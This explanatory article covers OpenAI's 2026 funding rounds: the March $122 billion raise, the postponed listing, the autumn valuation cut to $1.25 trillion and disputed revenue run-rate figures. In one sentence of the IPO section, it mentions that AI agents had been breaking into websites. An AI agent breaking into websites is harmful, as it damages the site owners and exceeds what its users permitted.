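# How OpenAI's 2026 fundraising targets changed, and why the October target fell to $20 billion

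## The March round, the postponed listing and how a private raise works

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is not listed on a stock exchange. When it needs capital, it sells new shares directly to a group of investors on common terms, in what is called a funding round. On 31 March 2026 it closed a $122 billion round that valued the company at $852 billion. In September it sought at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then reduced the target to about $20 billion.

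### How a private round runs

The company first proposes how much to raise and at what price. It shows investors its accounts and forecasts, and they negotiate. An investor that agrees promises a specific sum, called a commitment, but doesn't pay yet. A lead investor takes a large share of the round and usually helps set the terms for the other investors. When enough investors have agreed, the company holds a first close, in which the first group signs and pays while the round stays open to others. Later closes bring in the rest of the money, including any further instalments from investors who signed at the start. A company can therefore announce a round months before it has all the money, and it may never get the full sum if a commitment depends on a condition that isn't met.

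On 31 March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, committed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including money from co-investors. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the first closing was worth $10 billion and the second up to $30 billion. The full second amount depended on OpenAI restructuring its for-profit arm by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026. SoftBank itself paid $7.5 billion in April. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, and SoftBank made the last payment, of $22.5 billion, on 26 December, almost nine months after the original commitment (*Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025).

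The price of a round comes in two versions. The pre-money valuation is the agreed worth of the company before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. For the March 2026 round the sum is $852 billion minus $122 billion, or $730 billion pre-money. The new money bought $122 billion out of $852 billion, a stake of 14.3%. (Dividing by the pre-money figure gives 16.7%, which is too high, because the company owns the new cash as well once it comes in.)

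The same price can be calculated per share from a contract that Amazon filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), the company agreed to buy 50,895,254 shares for almost exactly $35 billion, or about $687.69 each. At that price, a $730 billion company has roughly 1.06 billion shares, and a $122 billion round adds about 177 million more.

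Existing owners end up with a smaller percentage of a company that holds more cash. SoftBank owned about 11% at the end of 2025. The new shares cut that to about 9.4%, and the $30 billion SoftBank put into the round bought another 3.5%. The total is close to the 13% that SoftBank had told its shareholders to expect.

These definitions also matter for the autumn figures, because the $852 billion includes the money raised in March, while the $1.4 trillion and the $1.25 trillion exclude the money to be raised in the next round. This is the right comparison for someone who bought in March, since it sets the company's value just after the March round against its value just before the next one.

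### From $110 billion to $122 billion

The March round had been in the works for months, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI first put a figure on it on 27 February, when *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI expected financial investors to join later.

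By 31 March the round had grown by $12 billion to $122 billion. This raised the post-money valuation from $840 billion to $852 billion, but the pre-money valuation had not changed, so investors were not paying a higher price.

OpenAI (2026) announced at the close that SoftBank had co-led the round with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm; D. E. Shaw Ventures; TPG, a private equity firm; MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi technology investment fund; and accounts that T. Rowe Price advises. Other participants included BlackRock, Fidelity, Sequoia, Temasek and the technology investor Coatue. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest earlier backer, had stayed out in February but joined by the close, though OpenAI did not publish how much it invested. Individual investors put in more than $3 billion through their banks, a channel OpenAI had not used before. The company also increased an existing credit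 line to about $4.7 billion and had borrowed nothing from it.

Still, the first three companies supplied 90% of the total, and two of them sell OpenAI the computing it runs on. On the day Amazon made its commitment, OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. The two deals depend on each other. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon's obligation to invest the later $35 billion ends if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ends. Amazon therefore had a commercial reason to invest, beyond any return on the shares. An ordinary fund has no such reason, so the $730 billion price is weaker evidence of what one would have paid.

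### Instalments and conditions

OpenAI accurately described the $122 billion as "committed capital". Amazon owed $15 billion on 31 March. It could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy them only if OpenAI reached certain milestones or went public in the United States by the end of 2028. Amazon blacked out the milestones in the public copy of the contract. In a joint press release with OpenAI, it described the terms more loosely, promising the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met".

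SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) scheduled three payments of $10 billion, for 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, and allowed the later two to be made earlier if OpenAI listed. SoftBank borrowed the first $10 billion from a short-term bank facility, according to *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and did the same in July, according to *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

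When OpenAI announced that the round had closed, at least $55 billion of it, or 45%, was not yet due. Amazon's $35 billion and SoftBank's second and third payments made up that amount. OpenAI's two announcements don't include a schedule for Nvidia's $30 billion.

The later money arrived, and Amazon paid its share more than two years before its commitment was due to lapse. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026), citing a securities filing, reported that Amazon had paid everything by the start of August. OpenAI had not listed by then, and Amazon did not disclose which milestones, if any, had released the money. Amazon was free to buy early, so the payment does not prove that OpenAI had met a milestone. SoftBank made its last payment on 1 October with the proceeds of bonds it had sold in September, then cancelled the bank facility, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元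 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese business news report on SoftBank's November results.

| When | Investor | Payment | Running total from the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March (due date) | Amazon | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 1 April | SoftBank | $10.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
| April to June | Amazon | $13.7 billion | $38.7 billion |
| 1 July | SoftBank | $10.0 billion | $48.7 billion |
| July | Amazon | $21.3 billion | $70.0 billion |
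| 1 October | SoftBank | $10.0 billion | $80.0 billion |

By 1 October, OpenAI could expect no further instalments from either company. Bloomberg had already reported on 15 September that OpenAI was considering another round, and on 29 September that it wanted at least $30 billion.

### The postponed listing

For most of the year, OpenAI's expected next step was an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI said on 8 June that it had filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC. The regulator reviews a draft prospectus confidentially, and the company publishes it only when it is ready to sell shares. OpenAI disclosed the filing because it expected the news to leak, according to the Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told employees that week to expect a listing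 "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026).

The listing date soon began to slip. On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) reported that on 19 August finance chief Sarah Friar told a staff meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner. 凤凰网's *OpenAI计划2027年或更早上市* (2026) gave more of Friar's remarks, which CNBC had obtained from two people familiar with them. Friar called the IPO a milestone and another financing, not a finishing line, and said the $122 billion from the March round gave the company flexibility. Friar also told staff not to worry if Anthropic, the maker of Claude and OpenAI's main rival, listed first.

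In an interview with the editor of Fortune on 11 September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," Altman said, "given everything happening with safety". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, connected the remark to that week's news. AI agents had been breaking into websites, and an Anthropic researcher who had once worked at OpenAI had resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Altman's argument was partly about control. OpenAI has a nonprofit alongside its commercial arm. Altman called this structure "incredibly complicated" but defended it, saying the company must be able to make decisions that do not obviously serve its business or its shareholders.

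On 29 September Altman told Bloomberg TV that OpenAI wanted to make such decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". OpenAI had made one the day before, when it cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of the company's internal safety standards. A listed company can cancel a product too, but its share price will react the same day and its new shareholders will want to know what the decision costs them.

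That is a coherent reason for waiting, but it cannot be the only one, because the plan had been drifting towards 2027 since June. According to Ma's summary of the New York Times report, a top consideration at that time was the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. SpaceX raised $85 billion, and its shares jumped and then quickly tumbled. Altman's September statement dropped the "if not sooner" in Friar's version. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted the safety fears as valid but wondered whether apocalyptic talk about the future is easier than talk about present concerns. The mood among buyers of new shares had also soured by then. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*, took OpenAI's return to private investors as a sign that a promising IPO season was stalling. Anthropic pressed on with its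 own listing even though its chief executive was calling just as loudly for slower development, so safety worries did not make an IPO impossible.

Friar described an IPO as one more financing, and postponing it delayed the money OpenAI would have raised by selling new shares to the public, even though the company had very large computing bills ahead. Amazon had already paid its $35 billion without waiting for a listing. People familiar with the September talks told Bloomberg that the new raise was a bridge round, meaning one that funds a company until a later event, and that it would stand in for the IPO. One of them added that investors were leading the demand. By late October, CNBC reported, OpenAI was pitching an "opportunistic" bridge, a word that suggests a company is taking money because the terms are good, not because it has run short. The two accounts could both be true, but both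 come from people close to a sale that was still going on.

### What a reported target is

Nearly everything public about the autumn round comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously and from some leaked documents. For the March round, by contrast, OpenAI published the total, SoftBank published its payment dates, and Amazon filed a legally binding contract. When Bloomberg reported the $30 billion target on 29 September, in a story that also ran as The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), its sources warned that the talks were early and could change. OpenAI declined to comment. According to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026), the technology news site The Information also reported that OpenAI had not yet signed a term sheet, the short document that sets out the main terms before lawyers draft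 the contracts.

A target at that stage is a negotiating position that reflects what the company hopes to get, and the people who pass it on may have a stake in the talks. The company gains if investors believe demand is strong, while an investor who wants a lower price gains from reports that others are reluctant. Reporters who promise anonymity rarely reveal which side a source is on, so readers cannot correct for the source's bias.

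Leaked documents are firmer evidence, but a pitch to investors shows only what the company asked for, not what anyone agreed to pay. Repeated coverage adds little, because dozens of outlets may carry the same number and most of them took it from a single report by Bloomberg, CNBC or the Financial Times.

A deal can be close to signing before all its terms are settled. On 22 October OpenAI told investors it wanted their signatures by the end of the following week, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. It had not yet decided how much it would raise.

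## How the price moved from $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion and then to $1.25 trillion

The price, at least, had settled at $1.25 trillion by 22 October. The press had reported four different valuations in a little over five weeks, and they came from different sides of the negotiation. Investors offered $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI asked for $1.4 trillion. Listed in order, the valuations can therefore look like a single price that rose and then fell.

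| First reported | Size | Valuation | Basis | First outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | — | about $1.2 trillion, proposed by investors | — | FT, with Bloomberg the same day |
| 16 September | — | at least $1.5 trillion, OpenAI's own view | — | New York Times |
| 29 September | at least $30 billion | about $1.4 trillion | pre-money | Bloomberg and The Information |
| 20 October | about $30 billion | more than $1.4 trillion | — | Reuters |
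| 22 October | up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | pre-money | CNBC, then Bloomberg and the FT |
| 30 October | about $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | accounts differ | FT |

A dash marks a detail that the coverage leaves open.

The price fell eight days before the FT reported a smaller fundraising target, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. So the reported target of up to $30 billion at $1.25 trillion lasted only about a week.

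### The investors' offer

According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, the FT broke the story on 15 September. The FT reported that large investors had started early talks with OpenAI about a round at roughly $1.2 trillion. Bloomberg published a similar story the same day. That week, The Information's newsletter *OpenAI’s Next Round* gave the figure as "$1.2 trillion or more" and also presented it as the outlet's own reporting. Some other coverage only appeared to confirm the story. Hilotin, in *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*, wrote that Reuters had "independently reported" the talks, then added that Reuters attributed them to the FT.

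The New York Times reported on 16 September that investors had proposed a price of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI believed it should get at least $1.5 trillion. OpenAI pointed to its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and to growing demand for Codex, its coding tool. The newspaper's sources stressed that OpenAI had not made a decision. One person told Bloomberg that any decision would depend on when OpenAI went public, and another said the extra money could let it delay the listing by one or two quarters.

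Some of that week's coverage overstated the proposed increase. *OpenAI надувают до $1,5 трлн* (2026), an account of the New York Times report by the Russian financial news agency ПРАЙМ, described $1.5 trillion as about double OpenAI's previous private valuation of $730 billion. That figure was March's pre-money valuation. The post-money valuation was $852 billion, and $1.5 trillion would have been 76% higher.

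### A price without a lead investor

By 29 September OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money. This was $100 billion less than it had reportedly thought it deserved two weeks earlier and $200 billion more than investors had proposed. Its sales had strengthened its case by then, with annualized revenue (a recent short period scaled up to a full year) nearing $70 billion, as Dina reported. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that a $1.4 trillion valuation could put OpenAI back above Anthropic's most recent private valuation.

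Investors normally submit terms, and a lead investor then negotiates the valuation with the company, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. OpenAI instead set the $1.4 trillion valuation itself and presented it to investors as a fixed price. On 5 October it still had not chosen a lead investor, so the $1.4 trillion was an asking price.

This can work well when a company has plenty of eager buyers, because it doesn't have to haggle with each of them and investors only have to decide how many shares to buy. It is harder to sustain when one group is expected to supply much of the money. MGX was discussing a syndicate of UAE funds that might invest as much as $10 billion, a third of the round, and a buyer that large is in a good position to ask for a lower price.

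The $1.4 trillion figure lasted about three weeks in public reports. On 20 October, Reuters was still reporting a raise of roughly $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026), which summarizes the agency's story. Reuters may have said "more than" only because it counted the new money, since $1.4 trillion plus $30 billion is $1.43 trillion. Its source was one person familiar with the talks, who may have had information that was a few days old.

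### The cut

On 22 October CNBC reported that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money. Bloomberg put the reduction from $1.4 trillion at $150 billion. The FT, citing documents it had seen, reported that the price fell because some investors had pushed back on the higher one.

That is the best available evidence on why the price fell, though there isn't much of it. "Some investors" could mean a few small funds or the group OpenAI expected to lead the round. Neither Dina's account of the FT report nor Young's (2026), *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*, names the objectors or gives the price they would have accepted.

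The lower price and the lead investors appeared in the press on the same day. CNBC's sources now described UAE investors as leading the round with Coatue, while Bloomberg's said Coatue was still in talks to co-lead. One would expect this timing if the lead investors had negotiated the valuation, as they usually do, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Young also reported that US tech stocks lost more than $1 trillion of their value on 22 October, after Meta said it needed to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" for AI and Nvidia's chief executive warned of a scarcity of capital. Those losses probably came too late to explain the new price, because CNBC's sources were already describing a nearly finished deal. Investors had been lowering their expectations for Anthropic as well, from a valuation of $2 trillion when it listed to about $1.5 trillion. That is a drop of 25%, compared with 10.7%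 for OpenAI.

If the New York Times had both opening positions right, investors got most of what they wanted. The final price was $50 billion above their offer and $250 billion below OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI gave up five-sixths of the gap. Both numbers came from anonymous sources, and the $1.2 trillion may have included the new money. If it included $30 billion in new money, the investors' offer without it was $1.17 trillion, and OpenAI did slightly better.

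### What the cut was worth

A 10.7% lower price gives an investor 12% more shares for the same money, because 1.4 divided by 1.25 is 1.12. Each stake in the table is again the new money divided by the post-money valuation.

| Terms reported | Pre-money | New money | Post-money | New investors' stake | Rise from $852 billion | Estimated price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $1,400 billion | $30 billion | $1,430 billion | 2.10% | 64% | $1,130 |
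| 22 October | $1,250 billion | $30 billion | $1,280 billion | 2.34% | 47% | $1,009 |
| 30 October | $1,250 billion | $20 billion | $1,270 billion | 1.57% | 47% | $1,009 |

The share prices are estimates scaled up from the $687.69 a share that Amazon agreed to pay in the March round. They assume that OpenAI has issued no other shares since.

The lower price cost OpenAI fairly little cash. The shares it would have sold for $30 billion at the old price would bring in $26.8 billion at the new one, or $3.2 billion less. Cutting the size of the round would reduce the cash raised by $10 billion. It would also leave existing owners with a slightly larger percentage of the company than under the September plan, because new investors would get 1.57% instead of 2.10%.

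The price matters more to existing owners because it changes the paper value of their stakes. SoftBank's stake of about 13% would be worth $182 billion at the September price and $162.5 billion at the October price, a difference of almost $20 billion.

The new investors had reason to argue over 10.7%, because investors in a bridge round hope to profit when the company lists at a higher price. If OpenAI lists at $1.5 trillion, the value it reportedly put on itself in September, and issues no more shares before then, someone who bought on the September terms would gain 4.9%, possibly after waiting well into 2027. That is a poor return for a risky investment that is hard to sell. On the terms of 22 October, the gain would be 17.2%.

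Under any of these terms, OpenAI was selling only a small share of itself. New investors had bought 14.3% of the company in March, but at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in October, OpenAI needed buyers for less than 2%. The same price per share then set the value of everyone else's holding, so a few enthusiastic investors can support a very high valuation even if most others think it excessive.

### Was it almost a down round?

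A down round is priced below the company's previous round. For OpenAI, that means a pre-money valuation below the March price of $852 billion. A price of $1.25 trillion is 47% above that, as Young also calculated. To reach the March price, OpenAI would have had to cut another $398 billion, or 32%, more than two and a half times the cut it had just made. Even the $1.2 trillion that investors proposed in September would have been 41% above the March price.

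Young noted that a staff share sale had valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. In such a sale, employees sell shares they already own, so no new money comes in and the pre-money and post-money valuations are the same. March's pre-money valuation of $730 billion was 46% higher. The October 2026 price of $1.25 trillion was therefore about as large a percentage rise as the previous one, while $1.4 trillion would have been a distinctly larger rise.

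Both percentages compare the value of the whole company and don't account for any other shares issued in the meantime. Startups commonly give shares to staff and sometimes use them to pay for acquisitions, and each new share reduces the gain on existing ones. If OpenAI had increased its share count by 3% since March, the rise per share would be 42%. Eliminating the gain would have required 47% more shares, which is implausible in seven months.

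A down round is priced below what investors previously paid. OpenAI only lowered its asking price, and the March investors were still well ahead on paper after the cut, so "almost a down round" is a poor description.

### Pre-money or post-money

Accounts differ on whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. CNBC described it as excluding that money. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reported that the FT had given the figure "on a post-money basis".

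CNBC's version is more likely to be right. Bloomberg had reported the $1.4 trillion as a pre-money figure, and its $150 billion cut compares like with like only if the new figure is pre-money too. If both descriptions were correct on the day they appeared, OpenAI would have lowered its pre-money price a second time on 30 October, to $1.23 trillion. But in Dina's account of the same FT report, only the size of the round changed that day, and the valuation was cut the week before. HedgeCo.Net or the FT may have used the wrong term, though only the signed contracts could settle it.

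Counting the $20 billion of new money as part of the $1.25 trillion would change the figures only slightly. The new investors' stake would be 1.60% instead of 1.57%, the rise since March would be 44% instead of 47%, and the estimated share price would be about $993 instead of $1,009.

### Other terms, and whether the price held

According to Dina, the FT reported two more terms on 30 October. The deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the Gulf, and wealthy individuals could buy in later through a retail offering at the same $1.25 trillion valuation.

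It is not public whether the UAE funds would share in the income from the leases. If they would, the computing option makes the price harder to interpret, much as Amazon's cloud contract did in March.

By early November, a different version of the September terms was circulating. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported on 6 November, in a brief titled *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, that OpenAI had originally sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion. These terms appear to combine the New York Times report of what OpenAI thought it was worth with the later Bloomberg report of how much it wanted to raise. The brief also said that OpenAI now planned to raise up to $20 billion in two parts.

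After 22 October, OpenAI reduced the amount it was seeking but did not lower the $1.25 trillion valuation again. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported the first money coming in at that price on 6 November. On 2 December Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, cited the FT in reporting that OpenAI had extended the round without changing the valuation or the $20 billion target.

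## What investors were told about revenue, losses and spending

Annualized revenue of nearly $70 billion had strengthened OpenAI's case for a higher price. On 8 October the FT, citing documents OpenAI had shared with its financial backers, reported a September figure close to $50 billion. The gap came mainly from two ways of counting the same sales, but the lower figure made the shares look far more expensive. OpenAI was also spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

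### How annualized revenue is calculated

Annualized revenue, or the run rate, is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company that sells $1 million in July and $2 million in September has a September run rate of $24 million, though it may sell much less over the calendar year. The measure is useful when a company grows so fast that last year's accounts are out of date, but it assumes that the latest month is typical. It also has no standard definition. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, a company can annualize revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to explain its method.

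Sales through partners also complicate revenue figures because they can be counted gross or net. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $1,000 a month to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $300 and passes $700 to the model's maker. The maker can record $1,000 in sales and $300 in expenses, which is the gross method, or just $700 in sales, which is the net method. Its annualized revenue is $12,000 by the gross method and $8,400 by the net method, but it receives the same $700 a month and makes the same profit either way.

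Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic counts the full $100 when a customer spends $100 through a cloud provider, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Mills that the choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

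### From $40 billion to $70 billion to $50 billion

In August, the press reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $40 billion at the end of July. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that the run rate had reached almost $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. CNBC reported $68 billion.

The documents in the FT's 8 October report also gave a lower figure for July, about $30 billion, according to 鲍's *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, a Chinese account of the FT's findings. Reuters confirmed the September figure the same day through its own source. KSL also ran the Reuters story, as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

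Later accounts conflict on when OpenAI admitted to the $50 billion. Landymore placed the admission in October in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), but three weeks later, in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026), wrote that it came in September, a month after OpenAI gave investors the higher number. October fits better, because the $50 billion describes the end of September and OpenAI could hardly have sent it out before the last days of that month. The FT and Reuters both had it by 8 October. The press reported the two figures only nine days apart. Reuters' source said OpenAI had indicated the higher one "at a separate event", without giving a date.

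### Who produced the $70 billion

According to 鲍, OpenAI's investors did the conversion themselves to compare the company with Anthropic. Reuters and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) both reported that OpenAI had given investors the figure. Mills reported that investors wanted a like-for-like number and that someone had "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to provide one, using information shared with investors. Most likely, investors asked for the comparison and OpenAI supplied it. That would make OpenAI responsible for the number, but not necessarily for how it reached the press, which reported it as ordinary annualized revenue.

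OpenAI has not explained the difference publicly. It did not respond to Reuters and declined to comment to others, so the explanation comes from anonymous sources, at least one of whom seemed to be defending the company. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* called that person's remarks to CNBC "an apparent pushback". OpenAI repeated the figure of roughly $50 billion to investors on 10 November, when it presented its third-quarter results.

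### Method or performance?

Those results provide a check on the anonymous explanation. Dina (2026), citing several outlets, reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was $10 billion. A run rate of $30 billion in July means $2.5 billion in sales that month, and $50 billion in September means about $4.2 billion. That leaves about $3.3 billion for August, halfway between the two.

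A run rate of $70 billion is inconsistent with OpenAI's own revenue figures. It would mean sales of $5.8 billion in September and only $4.2 billion in July and August together, or $2.1 billion a month. OpenAI averaged about $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter, when it took in $6.7 billion, and nobody has suggested that sales fell over the summer. So the $70 billion must have included something that OpenAI leaves out of its own revenue.

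The growth rates also suggest that sales did not collapse in late September. The higher figure was up more than 70% since the start of July and the lower one was up 77%. If sales had collapsed, the lower figure would have shown much weaker growth.

The size of the gap, $20 billion, is harder to explain. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to an analysis cited in the Reuters story on KSL. If OpenAI's partners kept the same percentage, they would have to sell $125 billion of its products a year to account for the gap, which is more than the entire $70 billion figure. OpenAI's partners must therefore keep a much larger share, or the higher figure included more than their share. The reports also name different partners. Reuters wrote that OpenAI leaves out sales made through clouds such as Amazon's and Google's, but Hürriyet Daily News reported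 that CNBC's source had mentioned partnerships with companies like Nvidia. Nvidia is better known as OpenAI's supplier than as a reseller of its products.

No public document reconciles the two totals. The difference in method explains why they differ, but doesn't show that $70 billion was a fair equivalent of Anthropic's number.

OpenAI's performance did become a problem later in the autumn. On 4 December the WSJ reported that the company's revenue run rate had ended November at roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations, which implies that OpenAI had expected around $62.5 billion. According to Forlini, the WSJ attributed at least part of the shortfall to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

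### The market reaction on 8 October

The FT's report lowered the share prices of companies that supply the AI industry. Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5% that day. Intel fell 5.3%, Nvidia 2.9% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, about 8%, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). 鲍 added that Applied Optoelectronics, which makes optical parts for data centers, fell 13%. Wheatley reported that the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% in its worst day since mid-August, while 鲍 reported a 1.4% fall. The market had opened lower before the report came out, so the revenue figure did not cause the whole fall.

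A change in counting method could give investors a reason to sell Nvidia shares, because they treat the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand for AI and use them to justify enormous spending on data centers. The net figure is also more useful to a supplier such as Oracle, because OpenAI cannot pay its bills with money that a partner keeps. Anyone who read $70 billion as OpenAI's own income overestimated what it had available to spend by 40%.

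### What the price meant as a multiple of revenue

Investors often describe a fast-growing company's price as a revenue multiple, which is its valuation divided by a year's sales. OpenAI's multiple varies considerably depending on which revenue figure they use.

| Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | 20 |
| $1.4 trillion | $50 billion | 28 |
| $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
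| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 20 |

The September asking price was 20 times revenue of $70 billion. An investor who applied the same multiple to the lower revenue figure of $50 billion would have offered $1 trillion, or 29% less. The price was actually cut by 10.7%, so the new investors paid a higher multiple of revenue than the September price had implied.

These multiples may not reflect how investors valued OpenAI, because no report describes how any of them arrived at a price. Investors who had seen OpenAI's accounts may have known the net figure all along. The multiples are comparable only with those of companies that count revenue the same way, so comparing OpenAI with Anthropic requires gross revenue for both or net revenue for both.

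A high multiple can be reasonable if sales are growing fast enough. If OpenAI's run rate had risen by another 77% in the fourth quarter, it would have reached about $88 billion by the end of December, and $1.25 trillion would have been only 14 times revenue. But the run rate was flat in October and November, so the multiple stayed at 25. Based on annualized third-quarter sales of $40 billion, the multiple was 31.

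### Growth after June

Before the flat autumn, revenue rose almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, after growing 18% the quarter before. Third-quarter revenue was nearly three times its level a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's sources. OpenAI had started 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the first half of the year had been slow and that growth picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. He also credited ChatGPT Work, a productivity application, and OpenAI's coding tools, Deutscher reported. He said enterprise sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The documents reported in October gave a more exact figure of 107% for growth in the enterprise run rate.

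These percentages imply that the consumer business did well too. If enterprise customers accounted for half of the $50 billion run rate in September, they accounted for about $12 billion at the start of the quarter, and the rest of the run rate grew 55%, from about $16 billion to $25 billion. Mills reported that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Advertising, which OpenAI introduced to ChatGPT in February, was still small, with a run rate of $1 billion in August.

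OpenAI reported the 77% growth for the third quarter alone. Deutscher and 鲍 both describe it as growth over a year, which makes it look much slower than it was. Annual growth of 77% would put the run rate in September 2025 at $28 billion, well above the $20 billion with which OpenAI started 2026.

Bloomberg attributed the recovery to new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a bigger push into AI agents. Price cuts can win customers who stay for years, but they also mean OpenAI has to do more computing for each dollar it earns. September's sales were well above the quarter's average, so even if sales stayed at September's rate, fourth-quarter revenue would rise to about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter.

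### The third-quarter loss

Reports give two figures for OpenAI's third-quarter loss. The WSJ saw documents showing an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, and OpenAI's adjusted figure excludes the shares it gives staff as pay. Those shares cost another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界, bringing the loss to $13.5 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the FT used the higher figure.

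| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied costs, without stock pay | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell by more than a quarter. But its costs rose by $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra cost. Some of that money may have gone into training models that will earn revenue later, but to break even, OpenAI will eventually need its revenue to grow by more than its costs.

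OpenAI presented these results on 10 November. By then it had cut the price and size of the round, and the first money had reportedly arrived four days earlier. Investors may have seen preliminary numbers during the negotiations, but the reports don't confirm this.

OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited documents described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron put its spending that year at $34 billion. A company can lose more than it spends only if the loss includes accounting charges that aren't spending, so multiplying the $13.5 billion by four and comparing the result with the 2025 total would be misleading.

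### Cash burn and computing contracts

A company's operating loss differs from the cash it uses up, and cash matters more when the company is raising money. Stock pay counts as a cost but uses no cash. A server uses cash when the company pays for it, but its cost is recorded over several years.

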